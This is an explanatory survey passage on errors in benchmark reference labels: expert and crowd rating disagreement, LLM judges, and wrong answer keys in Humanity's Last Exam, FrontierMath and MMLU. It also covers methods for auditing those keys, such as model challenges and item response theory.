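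Narayanan tested whether a weak judge or careless crowd workers explained the judge's low agreement with the crowd. As judges from the same model family increased in size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, their agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but their agreement with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge's did. The crowd workers were consistent with one another, with a correlation of about 0.62 between one worker's ratings and the average of the other four.

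The experts and the crowd workers seem to have responded to different things. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on which quality they were rating, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's ratings depended more on the source article. All 16 systems summarized the same articles, so these ratings are of little use for ranking the systems, however consistent they are.

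The experts were not necessarily right. They rated the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see one another's scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles ordered ratings and any number of raters. They may have corrected mistakes or conformed to one another's scores. The crowd workers had only one round and worked alone, so some of the difference between the panels could come from the procedure.

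### Comparing a judge with a person fairly

The claim that a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other has another weakness. Evaluators often compare the judge with the average or median of several people's ratings, but compare those people with one another individually. Either one smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than any single person's ratings.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measures the advantage that model judges of software work get from being compared with the median of several people's ratings when the people are compared only with one another. In one dataset, six volunteers rated how well 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for the change. Agreement among the volunteers was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, and GPT-4's agreement with their median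 was 0.75, so GPT-4 appeared to do better than a person. The researchers then compared each volunteer's ratings with the median of the other five. The agreement was 0.78, slightly higher than GPT-4's.

Contested items give judges another false advantage. On code summaries that all three raters had scored differently, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median far better than the raters agreed with one another. But selecting items because the raters disagree lowers the raters' measured agreement, while the judge's scores play no part in the selection. To measure this effect, He and colleagues held out one rater, called a summary contested if the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as the judge. This human judge beat the human baseline by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on summaries of Python code, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30 in the same test.

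Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the matched human baseline in all three datasets, although the difference on code readability was not statistically significant. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently score higher than those judges.

Readers often lack the information to make such corrections. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers on long-form text generation from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Most gave some information about their annotators, but only about half included the annotation guidelines. Many datasets also discard annotators' identities. Narayanan checked 13 collections used to validate judges, and only SummEval allowed an item-by-item comparison of two panels.

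### Safety proposals, where few people can judge

Some tasks can't be given to crowd workers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A good proposal may take months to carry out, and its value may depend on how future AI systems behave, so the benchmark uses researchers' preferences as its reference.

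Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to measure whether a defence works outside its test set. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first scored alone and stated how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

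Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair who had not taken part in the same discussion, so that conformity within a pair could not inflate agreement. Before discussion, agreement was 53%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, it was 49% across all judgements, so discussion did not improve agreement overall. Among judgements made with strong confidence, it was 68%, based on 65 comparisons. Agreement was higher still when the analysis included only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

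The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and the reference for each is the preference of one confident researcher. The estimate of 77% human agreement is indirect, because the two proposals in a pair often answer different questions and have different reviewers. It was calculated by drawing a random score for each proposal from the two reviewers who had not discussed it with that researcher, then checking whether the proposal with the higher score was the one the researcher preferred. On the 50 pairs for which another person had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

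A model could score higher than the 77% human agreement rate. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers make independent errors at the same rate. To agree 77% of the time, each must choose the better proposal about 87% of the time, since $0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.77$. A model that always chose the better one would therefore agree with the stored labels about 87% of the time.

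No model came near either figure. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The others included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the shortfall arose because the models and the researchers used different criteria. Both were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that anyway. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

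### Whether expert labels deserve more weight

Experts can catch errors in fluent answers that untrained readers would miss. A benchmark for medical or legal advice is also easier to defend if its annotators know medicine or law. But experts are the wrong sample for a leaderboard meant to predict which chatbot the public will enjoy using, and their preference for a more technical style would introduce error.

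The MultiPref votes include no independent evidence of which answer was right, so they cannot be used to determine which pool is better. However, two experts disagreed on half of the comparisons, which is a reason not to treat an expert label as a precise measurement. In SummEval, the crowd's ratings hardly varied with the system, which is stronger evidence in favour of the experts, but only for ranking summarisation systems. Narayanan recommends checking whether a panel's ratings distinguish the systems at all before using them. This check is not sufficient, because a panel could reliably separate systems by length or some other irrelevant feature.

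The transcripts of the *TASTE* discussions show why more expertise would not remove all disagreement. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to a researcher not knowing about earlier work. Better procedures or better-informed reviewers could prevent these. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. A larger panel could measure how experts divide on these questions, but its majority could still be wrong about the facts.

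Doing the research can sometimes show whether expectations about facts were right. Baig and colleagues point to earlier work that measured research taste by experimental results instead of expert preference. A model that disagrees with experts may be wrong, or it may have predicted the outcome better than they did. A benchmark whose only reference is expert preference counts both as errors.

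## FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam: answers written by specialists

Unlike the safety proposals in *TASTE*, a question in advanced mathematics or biochemistry usually has a right answer, but sometimes only a handful of people can work it out. The specialists who write such questions for benchmarks also supply the answers, so each reference answer may depend on one person's work. Two well-known benchmarks of this kind are Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, and later audits found errors in a large share of both.

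### Who wrote the answers and who checked them

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how its organisers, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built it. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions, each with an answer and a written solution called the rationale. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship of the paper for any accepted question.

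Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then read the questions, but they did not have to confirm that the answers were right. Under the instructions in the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers were to spend three to five minutes on each question and did not have to check a rationale fully if that would take more than five. That is enough time to notice a vague question but not to redo a long derivation.

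The research group Epoch AI took more care over correctness with FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it, and other mathematicians reviewed every problem for errors and ambiguities. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can compare with the key, and a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing it.

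Even a good mathematician may be unable to check a FrontierMath problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the hardest and said they "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve". A reviewer from the right field can either spend days solving the problem independently or read the author's solution, which is quicker but makes it easy to repeat the author's mistake. Answers that are hard to guess are also hard to check by eye. A reviewer can't tell from a twelve-digit number that the author dropped a term halfway through the solution.

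### How a difficulty filter keeps wrong keys

HLE's organisers wanted questions that the models of the time could not answer. Before human review, they tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested text-only questions on two more models. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question went forward if at most one model answered correctly, since a single correct answer could be chance.

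As in the earlier example of a screened test, a model that solved a question correctly was still marked wrong if the contributor's answer was wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them, or 5%, have wrong keys. If the models solve 90% of the 950 sound questions, the filter leaves 95 of them. If no model's answer matches a wrong key, all 50 faulty questions remain too. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 50/145, or 34%.

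In general, if a share $e$ of the submissions have wrong keys and the models solve a share $r$ of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

$$e' = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

Better models increase the share of wrong answer keys among the surviving questions. If the models solve 99% of the sound questions, only about ten of those remain alongside the 50 faulty ones, so 84% of the surviving keys are wrong.

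In practice, the filter does catch some wrong answer keys. If a contributor's mistake is a common misconception, a model may make the same mistake and match the key, and the question is then rejected. The filter is therefore most likely to miss unusual mistakes, such as a slip in arithmetic.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 passed the filter. They later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. Wrong answer keys in only 2.9% of the attempts would produce that figure if every faulty submission passed the filter and the later stages removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate. This calculation is rough, since contributors could revise a question and try again, but it shows that they need not have been careless. Contributors also got no warning of a mistake from the filter, because they saw the models fail,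 which was the result the organisers were paying for.

### The dispute over biology and chemistry

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only questions in biology and chemistry. It checked the answers using independent specialists and an AI agent that searches and reads scientific papers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the contradicted share as 29% and reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

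The organisers replied with their own review, in which several experts examined each question and the question's author could respond to them. They found about 18% disagreement on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when they counted a question as faulty if even one reviewer objected. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the official answer using an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how many people reviewed each question.

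The organisers' other two arguments are weaker. The first is that some answers come from contributors' own unpublished experiments. That could explain why an auditor finds no support for an answer, but it is less convincing when published papers contradict the answer. It also means that no one else can readily check these answers. The second is that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for a source that proved one option right. This is a fair objection to the audit, but specialists can disagree about which option is most plausible.

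Even if the organisers are right on every point, nearly one in five answers in these subjects is still disputed. Their estimate of 15.4% for the whole benchmark comes from students who fully solved a sample of 200 questions (300 in Phan and colleagues' preprint). With a sample that small, sampling error alone makes the estimate uncertain by four or five points either way.

### Repairing the exam question by question

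In February 2026 a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released a checked version of all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately. The first stage had three steps:

1. Outside specialists marked each part as valid or invalid.
2. Several models tried the question eight times each, and the team compared their answers with the key.
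3. Alibaba's own specialists weighed this evidence and accepted the item only if they found no problem with the question or the answer.

Only 668 items, or 27%, passed without changes. In the second stage, two teams of specialists independently proposed repairs to the faulty items, models generated others, and a final group of specialists chose a version that still tested what the author intended. This produced 1,143 repaired items. The remaining 689 are labeled uncertain because the experts could not agree or lacked the knowledge to settle the answer.

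Many repairs changed only the rationale, which is not used in scoring, and an uncertain item may be correct, so the 668 does not mean that 73% of HLE is wrong. The researchers sorted the errors into 19 types, five for questions, ten for rationales and four for answers. An answer can be incorrect, incomplete, too vague to verify, or written in a notation that garbles its meaning. In all five subjects that the team repaired, most faulty answers were simply incorrect. One medical answer, for instance, named the wrong part of the brainstem as the source of a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye.

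Some of the corrections are debatable. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a large model accepts or rejects each word. One question is what share of the draft the large model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because the two passes use different computing routines that produce slightly different numbers. The new answer is exactly 1, the algorithm's theoretical result, but an engineer who had run the test might well prefer the original answer.

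The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. Repaired items here are those whose question or answer changed.

| Model | All items, original | All items, HLE-Verified | Repaired items, original | Repaired items, HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
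| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points, and their ranking stayed the same, except that the new key broke a tie. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the repaired items and 9.95 on the whole set, so the team must have repaired about 26% of the items. The same calculation gives the same figure for four of the other models. This is higher than the organisers' 15.4%, partly because it includes repairs to wording and notation.

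The repaired items were also easier than the others, at least for the weaker models. Assuming they make up 26% of the set, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered only about 24% of the untouched items and 43% of the repaired ones. Gemini 3 Pro did almost equally well on both, with 48% on the untouched items and 49% on the repaired ones. A difficulty filter would produce this pattern, because a quite ordinary question could pass it if the answer key was wrong, while a sound question had to be hard. But the pattern would also appear if the repairs had moved the answer key towards answers that most models give, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

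### FrontierMath's second version

The FrontierMath announcement does not describe a rule that current models must fail to solve a problem. For the first error estimate, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a full human review.

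Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists changes separately for Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, which is research mathematics.

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
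| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The changes affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Errors were about as common in Tier 4 as in the easier Tiers 1–3, but Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of 128 in Tiers 1–3.

The 42% is about eight times the first estimate. The two figures cover different sets of problems because the benchmark grew in between, but the second reviewers in 2024 probably missed most of the errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter published the same day, calls the errors "small but critical". People tend to overlook small errors when reading someone else's solution, and when the answer is a single exact value, one error is enough to make the key wrong.

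Epoch AI reports that scores rose across the board on version 2 and that the models ranked in a similar order. Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The equation for measured accuracy suggests how much the old key could have hidden. Assume that each of the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1–3 had a wrong key. A wrong answer from the model would almost never match a wrong key, because the answers are so hard to guess, so $q$ is close to zero. A model with a true accuracy of 87% would then have scored

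$$0.87 \times \frac{172}{300} \approx 0.50$$

The real loss was smaller if some of the corrections only clarified the wording. Still, someone who saw a score of 50% on the old version could have concluded that the model couldn't solve half of the problems, when errors in the answer key caused most of its failures.

### Letting a model challenge the key

Models helped find the errors in both benchmarks. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* makes this a standard part of scoring, called audit-then-score. The research team was building a benchmark for systems that check claims in long AI-written research reports. It hired specialists with doctorates to label claims from their own fields as supported or not, and hid among these claims some whose correct labels it already knew. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

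The procedure treats those first labels as provisional:

1. A model checks each claim and compares its verdict with the stored label.
2. If they differ, the model must submit evidence and a written argument against the label.
3. An auditor, who may be one of the same specialists, compares this case with the original reason for the label.
4. If the model's case is stronger, the auditor changes the label.
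5. The evaluator then scores the model against the updated labels.

After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. Amazon attributes the improvement to changing the experts' task from labelling to auditing. A labeller has to find the relevant papers, read them and reach a verdict, while an auditor only has to decide which of two written cases is better.

This method keeps changing the reference, so a score from the second round is not comparable with one from the fourth unless the evaluator keeps the model's old answers and scores them again. HLE's organisers face the same problem with HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they plan to update regularly.

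### Whether models are correcting their own exam

A key that a model helped to revise might favour that model, even with a perfect auditor. Suppose, for example, that a benchmark has 1,000 claims, each either supported or not. The key is wrong on 200 of them and the model on 100, and the key's errors are independent of the model's.

| | Key correct | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model correct** | 720, no challenge | 180, challenge succeeds |
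| **Model wrong** | 80, challenge fails | 20, no challenge |

Before the audit, the model agrees with the key on 740 claims and scores 74%, although its true accuracy is 90%. The auditor corrects 180 labels, leaving 20 errors in the key. The model made the same mistake on all 20, so it never flagged them, and its wrong answers there are marked correct. Its score rises to 92%. A second model that is equally accurate, but whose errors are independent of the first model's, scores 88.4% on the new key. The audit has made the key much more accurate, but it has also given the first model a 3.6-point lead that doesn't reflect any difference in accuracy.

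The evaluator could reduce this advantage by letting every model on the leaderboard challenge the key, or by sending the auditor a random sample of the claims on which the model and the key agree. Neither change would help if a fluent argument persuades the auditor to accept a wrong answer.

Amazon's hidden claims are the best evidence that audits improve an answer key, because their correct labels did not depend on the challenger or the auditor. If the rest of the benchmark resembles these claims, about 9% of the final labels are still wrong, which could bias comparisons between systems. Amazon's own fact checker, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on the benchmark, and a strong earlier research system scored 69.1%. In the worst case, DeepFact-Eval agrees with every wrong label and the earlier system agrees with none. Their true accuracies would then be about 74% and 78%, putting the earlier system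 ahead. That case is extreme, but the possible bias makes DeepFact-Eval's 14-point lead less certain.

Alibaba, which produced HLE-Verified, also makes the Qwen models. If its repairs favoured Qwen, Qwen3-Max-Thinking should have gained more than the other models. Zhai and colleagues give its gain as 8.2 points in one place and 8.9 in another, and the average for the seven models was 9.0, so the repairs show no sign of favouring Qwen. This comparison cannot detect a repaired answer that contains a mistake all the models share, because it would raise every score. The speculative decoding question may be an example, if most models give the textbook answer and the specialists found it persuasive.

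Wrong answers are easier to catch in mathematics. One of HLE's faulty keys was a general formula, which Zhai and colleagues disproved by working out small cases. That check does not depend on who proposed the correction. It also helps when answers are nearly impossible to guess. If a model and a FrontierMath author separately arrive at the same large number, both are probably right, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. This agreement is weaker evidence for the 135 corrected problems if a similar model suggested the new answer. Epoch AI has since built a benchmark of 68 problems that has no answer key and requires the model to write a proof that a program can check.

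## MMLU: exam answers inherited from the web

Most answers in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) were copied from existing sources, whereas FrontierMath's were worked out by its creators. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in 2020, after students had collected questions from free online sources such as practice exams and textbook quizzes. It has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with four options and one keyed answer. MMLU became a standard test of general knowledge, but developers ran it inconsistently. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) therefore tested many models with the same prompts and published all their answers.

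Copying answers from existing exams saves a lot of work, because each exam comes with a key that whoever set it has presumably checked. Truong points out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that auditing so many questions across so many fields by hand takes a great deal of work. At ten minutes a question, working out every answer once would take about 2,300 hours, and nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects. But a copied key can contain errors from the original exam or from the copying.

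### How a wrong answer gets in

Some exams have errors in their original answer keys, and even a perfect copy would reproduce them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on real statistics exams, found wrong keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam. One of these keys listed three sampling methods in the wrong order.

Copying the questions into MMLU introduced more errors. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, traced many of the questions back to their sources. In college chemistry, some questions that ran over several lines were split in the wrong place, so that part of the question became option A and the real option D was lost. Other items had the right text but a different answer letter from the source. For a virology question about the best current way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, MMLU's key is to send European and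 American army teams to West Africa, but the source textbook's quiz gives a different answer.

Questions can also lose the context that made them answerable. An econometrics item refers to "equation 16" without including it. The missing context is harder to spot in the law and accounting questions, which look complete but depend on unstated American rules. A lawyer in another country could give an answer that is correct under local law and get no credit.

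Answers can also go out of date. Some of the machine learning questions come from old quizzes and no longer apply, and a change in accounting standards could make a correct answer wrong. In other cases, the sources disagree. MMLU's answer about how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013 seems to match the website Our World in Data but conflicts with a Transparency International survey.

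### How errors pass into other benchmarks

Later benchmarks reused MMLU's questions, much as MMLU had reused exam questions. MMLU-Pro, a harder version, filtered the questions, added more options and rechecked some of the answers. According to Gema and colleagues, errors from the original survived. Filtering out easy questions can increase the share of wrong answer keys, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, and an added option creates a new error if it is also correct.

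JudgeBench, a test of LLM judges, builds on MMLU-Pro. It shows the judge two answers to a question and treats the one that matches MMLU-Pro's key as correct. If the key is wrong, a judge that picks the right answer gets no credit. An error made in copying a textbook quiz can therefore pass through MMLU and MMLU-Pro into JudgeBench, which tests a different skill.

When MMLU is translated, any errors in its answer key carry over into the new language. Translation also makes missing context a bigger problem, because someone reading a law question in Hindi has less reason to assume that it is about American law. In 2024, Singh and colleagues examined MMLU for cultural bias when they built Global MMLU, a multilingual version, but a question without such bias can still have the wrong answer marked as correct.

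### Checking 5,700 questions by hand

To find out how common the errors are, Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each subject and had 14 experts check them. The result is MMLU-Redux. For each question, the experts searched for the original source and then worked through four steps:

1. Is the question clear and complete?
2. Are the options clear?
3. Is exactly one option correct?
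4. Is that option the one in MMLU's key?

The first "no" determined the type of error. Weighting the results by subject size gives an estimated error rate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark. Sampling error alone makes this uncertain by about one percentage point either way.

| Error | Estimated share of MMLU | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | The question refers to an earlier question that is missing |
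| Unclear options | 0.44% | One option has been split into two |
| No correct option | 0.62% | The correct option disappeared when five options became four |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | Two options are equivalent logical formulas |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | The source has B and MMLU has C |

Only about one error in five is a wrong answer key. On the other flawed questions, a perfect model could sometimes still get the mark, either by guessing what an unclear question means or by picking the keyed option when two are correct. It would therefore lose less than 6.49%, and its expected score is between 93.5% and 98.6%.

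The errors are also very unevenly spread. Nine subjects had none in the sample, while these five had the most:

| Subject | Questions in MMLU | Faulty, out of 100 | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | Wrong key (33) |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | Unclear question (14) |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | Wrong key (21) |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | More than one correct option (11) |
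| Human sexuality | 131 | 17 | Unclear question (11) |

Virology has the highest error rate, but professional law has so many questions that it accounts for about 30% of the estimated errors, compared with 10% for virology. The experts did not always agree on whether a question was faulty. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 1.0 for formal logic but 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality.

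Models usually scored lower on the faulty questions. In professional law and formal logic, however, some models did as well or better on them, which Gema and colleagues suggest may be a sign of contamination. A simpler explanation is that most of the faulty questions in both subjects have more than one correct option (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in formal logic), so a model can match the answer key without having seen it before.

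The team also tested whether four models of the time could find the errors. Claude 3 Opus, given passages from Wikipedia, did best. It caught 83% of the faulty questions but also flagged many sound ones, so it scored only 42 out of 100 on a measure that counts both kinds of mistake and gives more weight to missed errors.

### When twelve models disagree with the key

Another approach is to have models answer the questions as usual and look for keyed answers that none of them choose. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder did this in a preprint of 1 December 2026, described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same option, which differed from the key.

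MMLU-Redux had already found errors in 34 of these questions. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more errors and left six unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the second.

One question asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The standard formula for GDP shows why they were right:

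$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + (X - M)$$

Here $C$ is consumption, $I$ investment, $G$ government spending, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. Suppose a household pays $500 for the system. Consumption and imports both rise by $500, so net exports, $X - M$, fall by $500. These changes cancel, so GDP stays the same. Subtracting the import without adding the purchase to consumption would produce the key's answer. That answer would also follow if the household had bought this system instead of a $500 American-made one, since total consumption would then stay the same.

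The 34 errors from MMLU-Redux are the stronger half of the evidence because its experts had not seen the twelve models' answers. Models can agree on a wrong answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of items.

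An error in a shared source can lead every model to give the same wrong answer. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a 59-question test about published documents, such as European regulations, that were later officially corrected. Five models all gave the same version of the answer on nine questions, and on three of these it was the uncorrected version. For example, all five answered that a certain test for plastics in contact with food is optional, as in the original regulation, although the corrected text makes it mandatory.

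When the models all agreed, they were wrong in three of nine cases there and in two of 63 on MMLU. The difference probably comes from where the errors originated. The uncorrected regulation was an official publication, and the models may well have learned from it. An error made while copying a quiz into MMLU appears only in MMLU and datasets derived from it, while textbooks and websites still have the right answer.

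### Why unanimity misses most errors

The method's recall is much lower than its precision. MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys for 85 of the 5,406 questions. The twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 of those original keys, so an evaluator who relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

Good models can easily fall short of unanimity. If each of twelve models independently gives the right answer 93% of the time, all twelve will do so on only

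$$0.93^{12} \approx 0.42$$

of the questions. One slip is enough to hide an error, and so is one model that has memorised the wrong key.

The 60% also gives a rough estimate of the remaining errors. If unanimity catches 34 of every 85 wrong keys, the 29 new errors imply 29 × 85/34 ≈ 73 wrong keys among the questions that MMLU-Redux had not covered, and about 44 of these would still be undetected. This assumes that the new errors are as easy for models to catch as the known ones.

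As in the audit-then-score example, auditing disputed labels leaves in place the wrong labels that models agree with. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used a group of language models to flag doubtful labels in older datasets. Four of the five datasets test whether a text is factually consistent with its source, and the fifth is SummEval, the collection of rated summaries. They found a substantial number of errors, and correcting them raised the models' scores significantly. This is good evidence that some of the models' apparent mistakes were label errors. The size of the increase is less informative, since auditing labels that models dispute is much more likely to raise their scores than to lower them.

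### Finding wrong keys from the pattern of answers

Unanimity treats eleven votes out of twelve the same as none, and counts a weak model's vote as much as a strong one's. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, uses the whole pattern. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They modelled the probability that a model's answer matches the key as

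$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ determines how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability is near $c$ for very weak models, which mostly guess, and near $d$ for very strong ones.

If the key is correct, $d$ should be close to 1, because a strong enough model will find the answer. If the key is wrong, $d$ is close to 0, because strong models will converge on some other option and match the key less often than weak models do. The table shows both cases for a four-option item with $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.25$.

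| | Weak model ($\theta = -2$) matches the key | Strong model ($\theta = 2$) matches the key |
|---|---|---|
| Correct key ($d = 1$) | 34% | 91% |
| Wrong key ($d = 0$) | 22% | 3% |

In this example, the strong model is about eleven times as likely to miss the keyed answer when the key is wrong as when it is right (97% versus 9%). For the weak model the ratio is only 1.2, so its answer is little help in judging whether the key is right.

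Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better, so that wrong labels would not distort the scale. They then fitted the curve to each item twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flagged the item if the second curve fit the answers better. They flagged 874 items, about 5% of those they fitted. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels.

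A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key, came close, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. Counting all models equally gave 73.5%, so most of the benefit comes from relying on the strongest models. The number of models also matters. For the 100 most suspicious items, the full method's precision was 98% with 114 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

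These percentages depend on GPT-5.4's judgment. Nobody could recheck 20,000 items by hand, so GPT-5.4 read the arguments of strong models on both sides of each item and decided whether the label was right. If strong models share a mistake, they can flag a correct label, and GPT-5.4 can then wrongly confirm the flag. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but the other models could still share its mistakes.

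GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows how the method can flag a question whose answer key is correct. Two experts had to answer each question correctly before it could enter the set, and Land and Bikel assumed that all its keys were right. The method still flagged six of the 165 questions. On those six, the weaker models had guessed almost at random, while the stronger ones had converged on a plausible wrong option. A wrong key can produce the same pattern of responses, so a person has to check a flagged question before changing its key.

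### Inherited errors in the flagged items

Inspecting the flagged items confirmed that later benchmarks had copied mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, sometimes into many generated variants of one question. The method flagged 14 of 97 JudgeBench knowledge items, whose reference answers come from MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench had used a language model to recheck the answers and dropped any item where the model's answer differed from the key, but some errors evidently remained.

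The rule for building the benchmark produced bad labels more often than inheritance did. In RM-Bench, which tests models that score other models' answers, the answer labeled better is sometimes very short, while the one labeled worse is detailed but has an error added. Sometimes the short answer says so little that the detailed one is still more useful. In the subset built to make this contrast hardest, the method flagged 32% of the items.

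Wrong labels can also help detect contamination, since a model is less likely to agree with them if its training data did not include the test items. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which developers use to score answers during training, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels in preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data included 40 million comparisons from public sources, which may have contained the test items or close variants. Land and Bikel could not check this because the model's developers have not released the data. Tuning the model to do well on these benchmarks could also have caused the high agreement.

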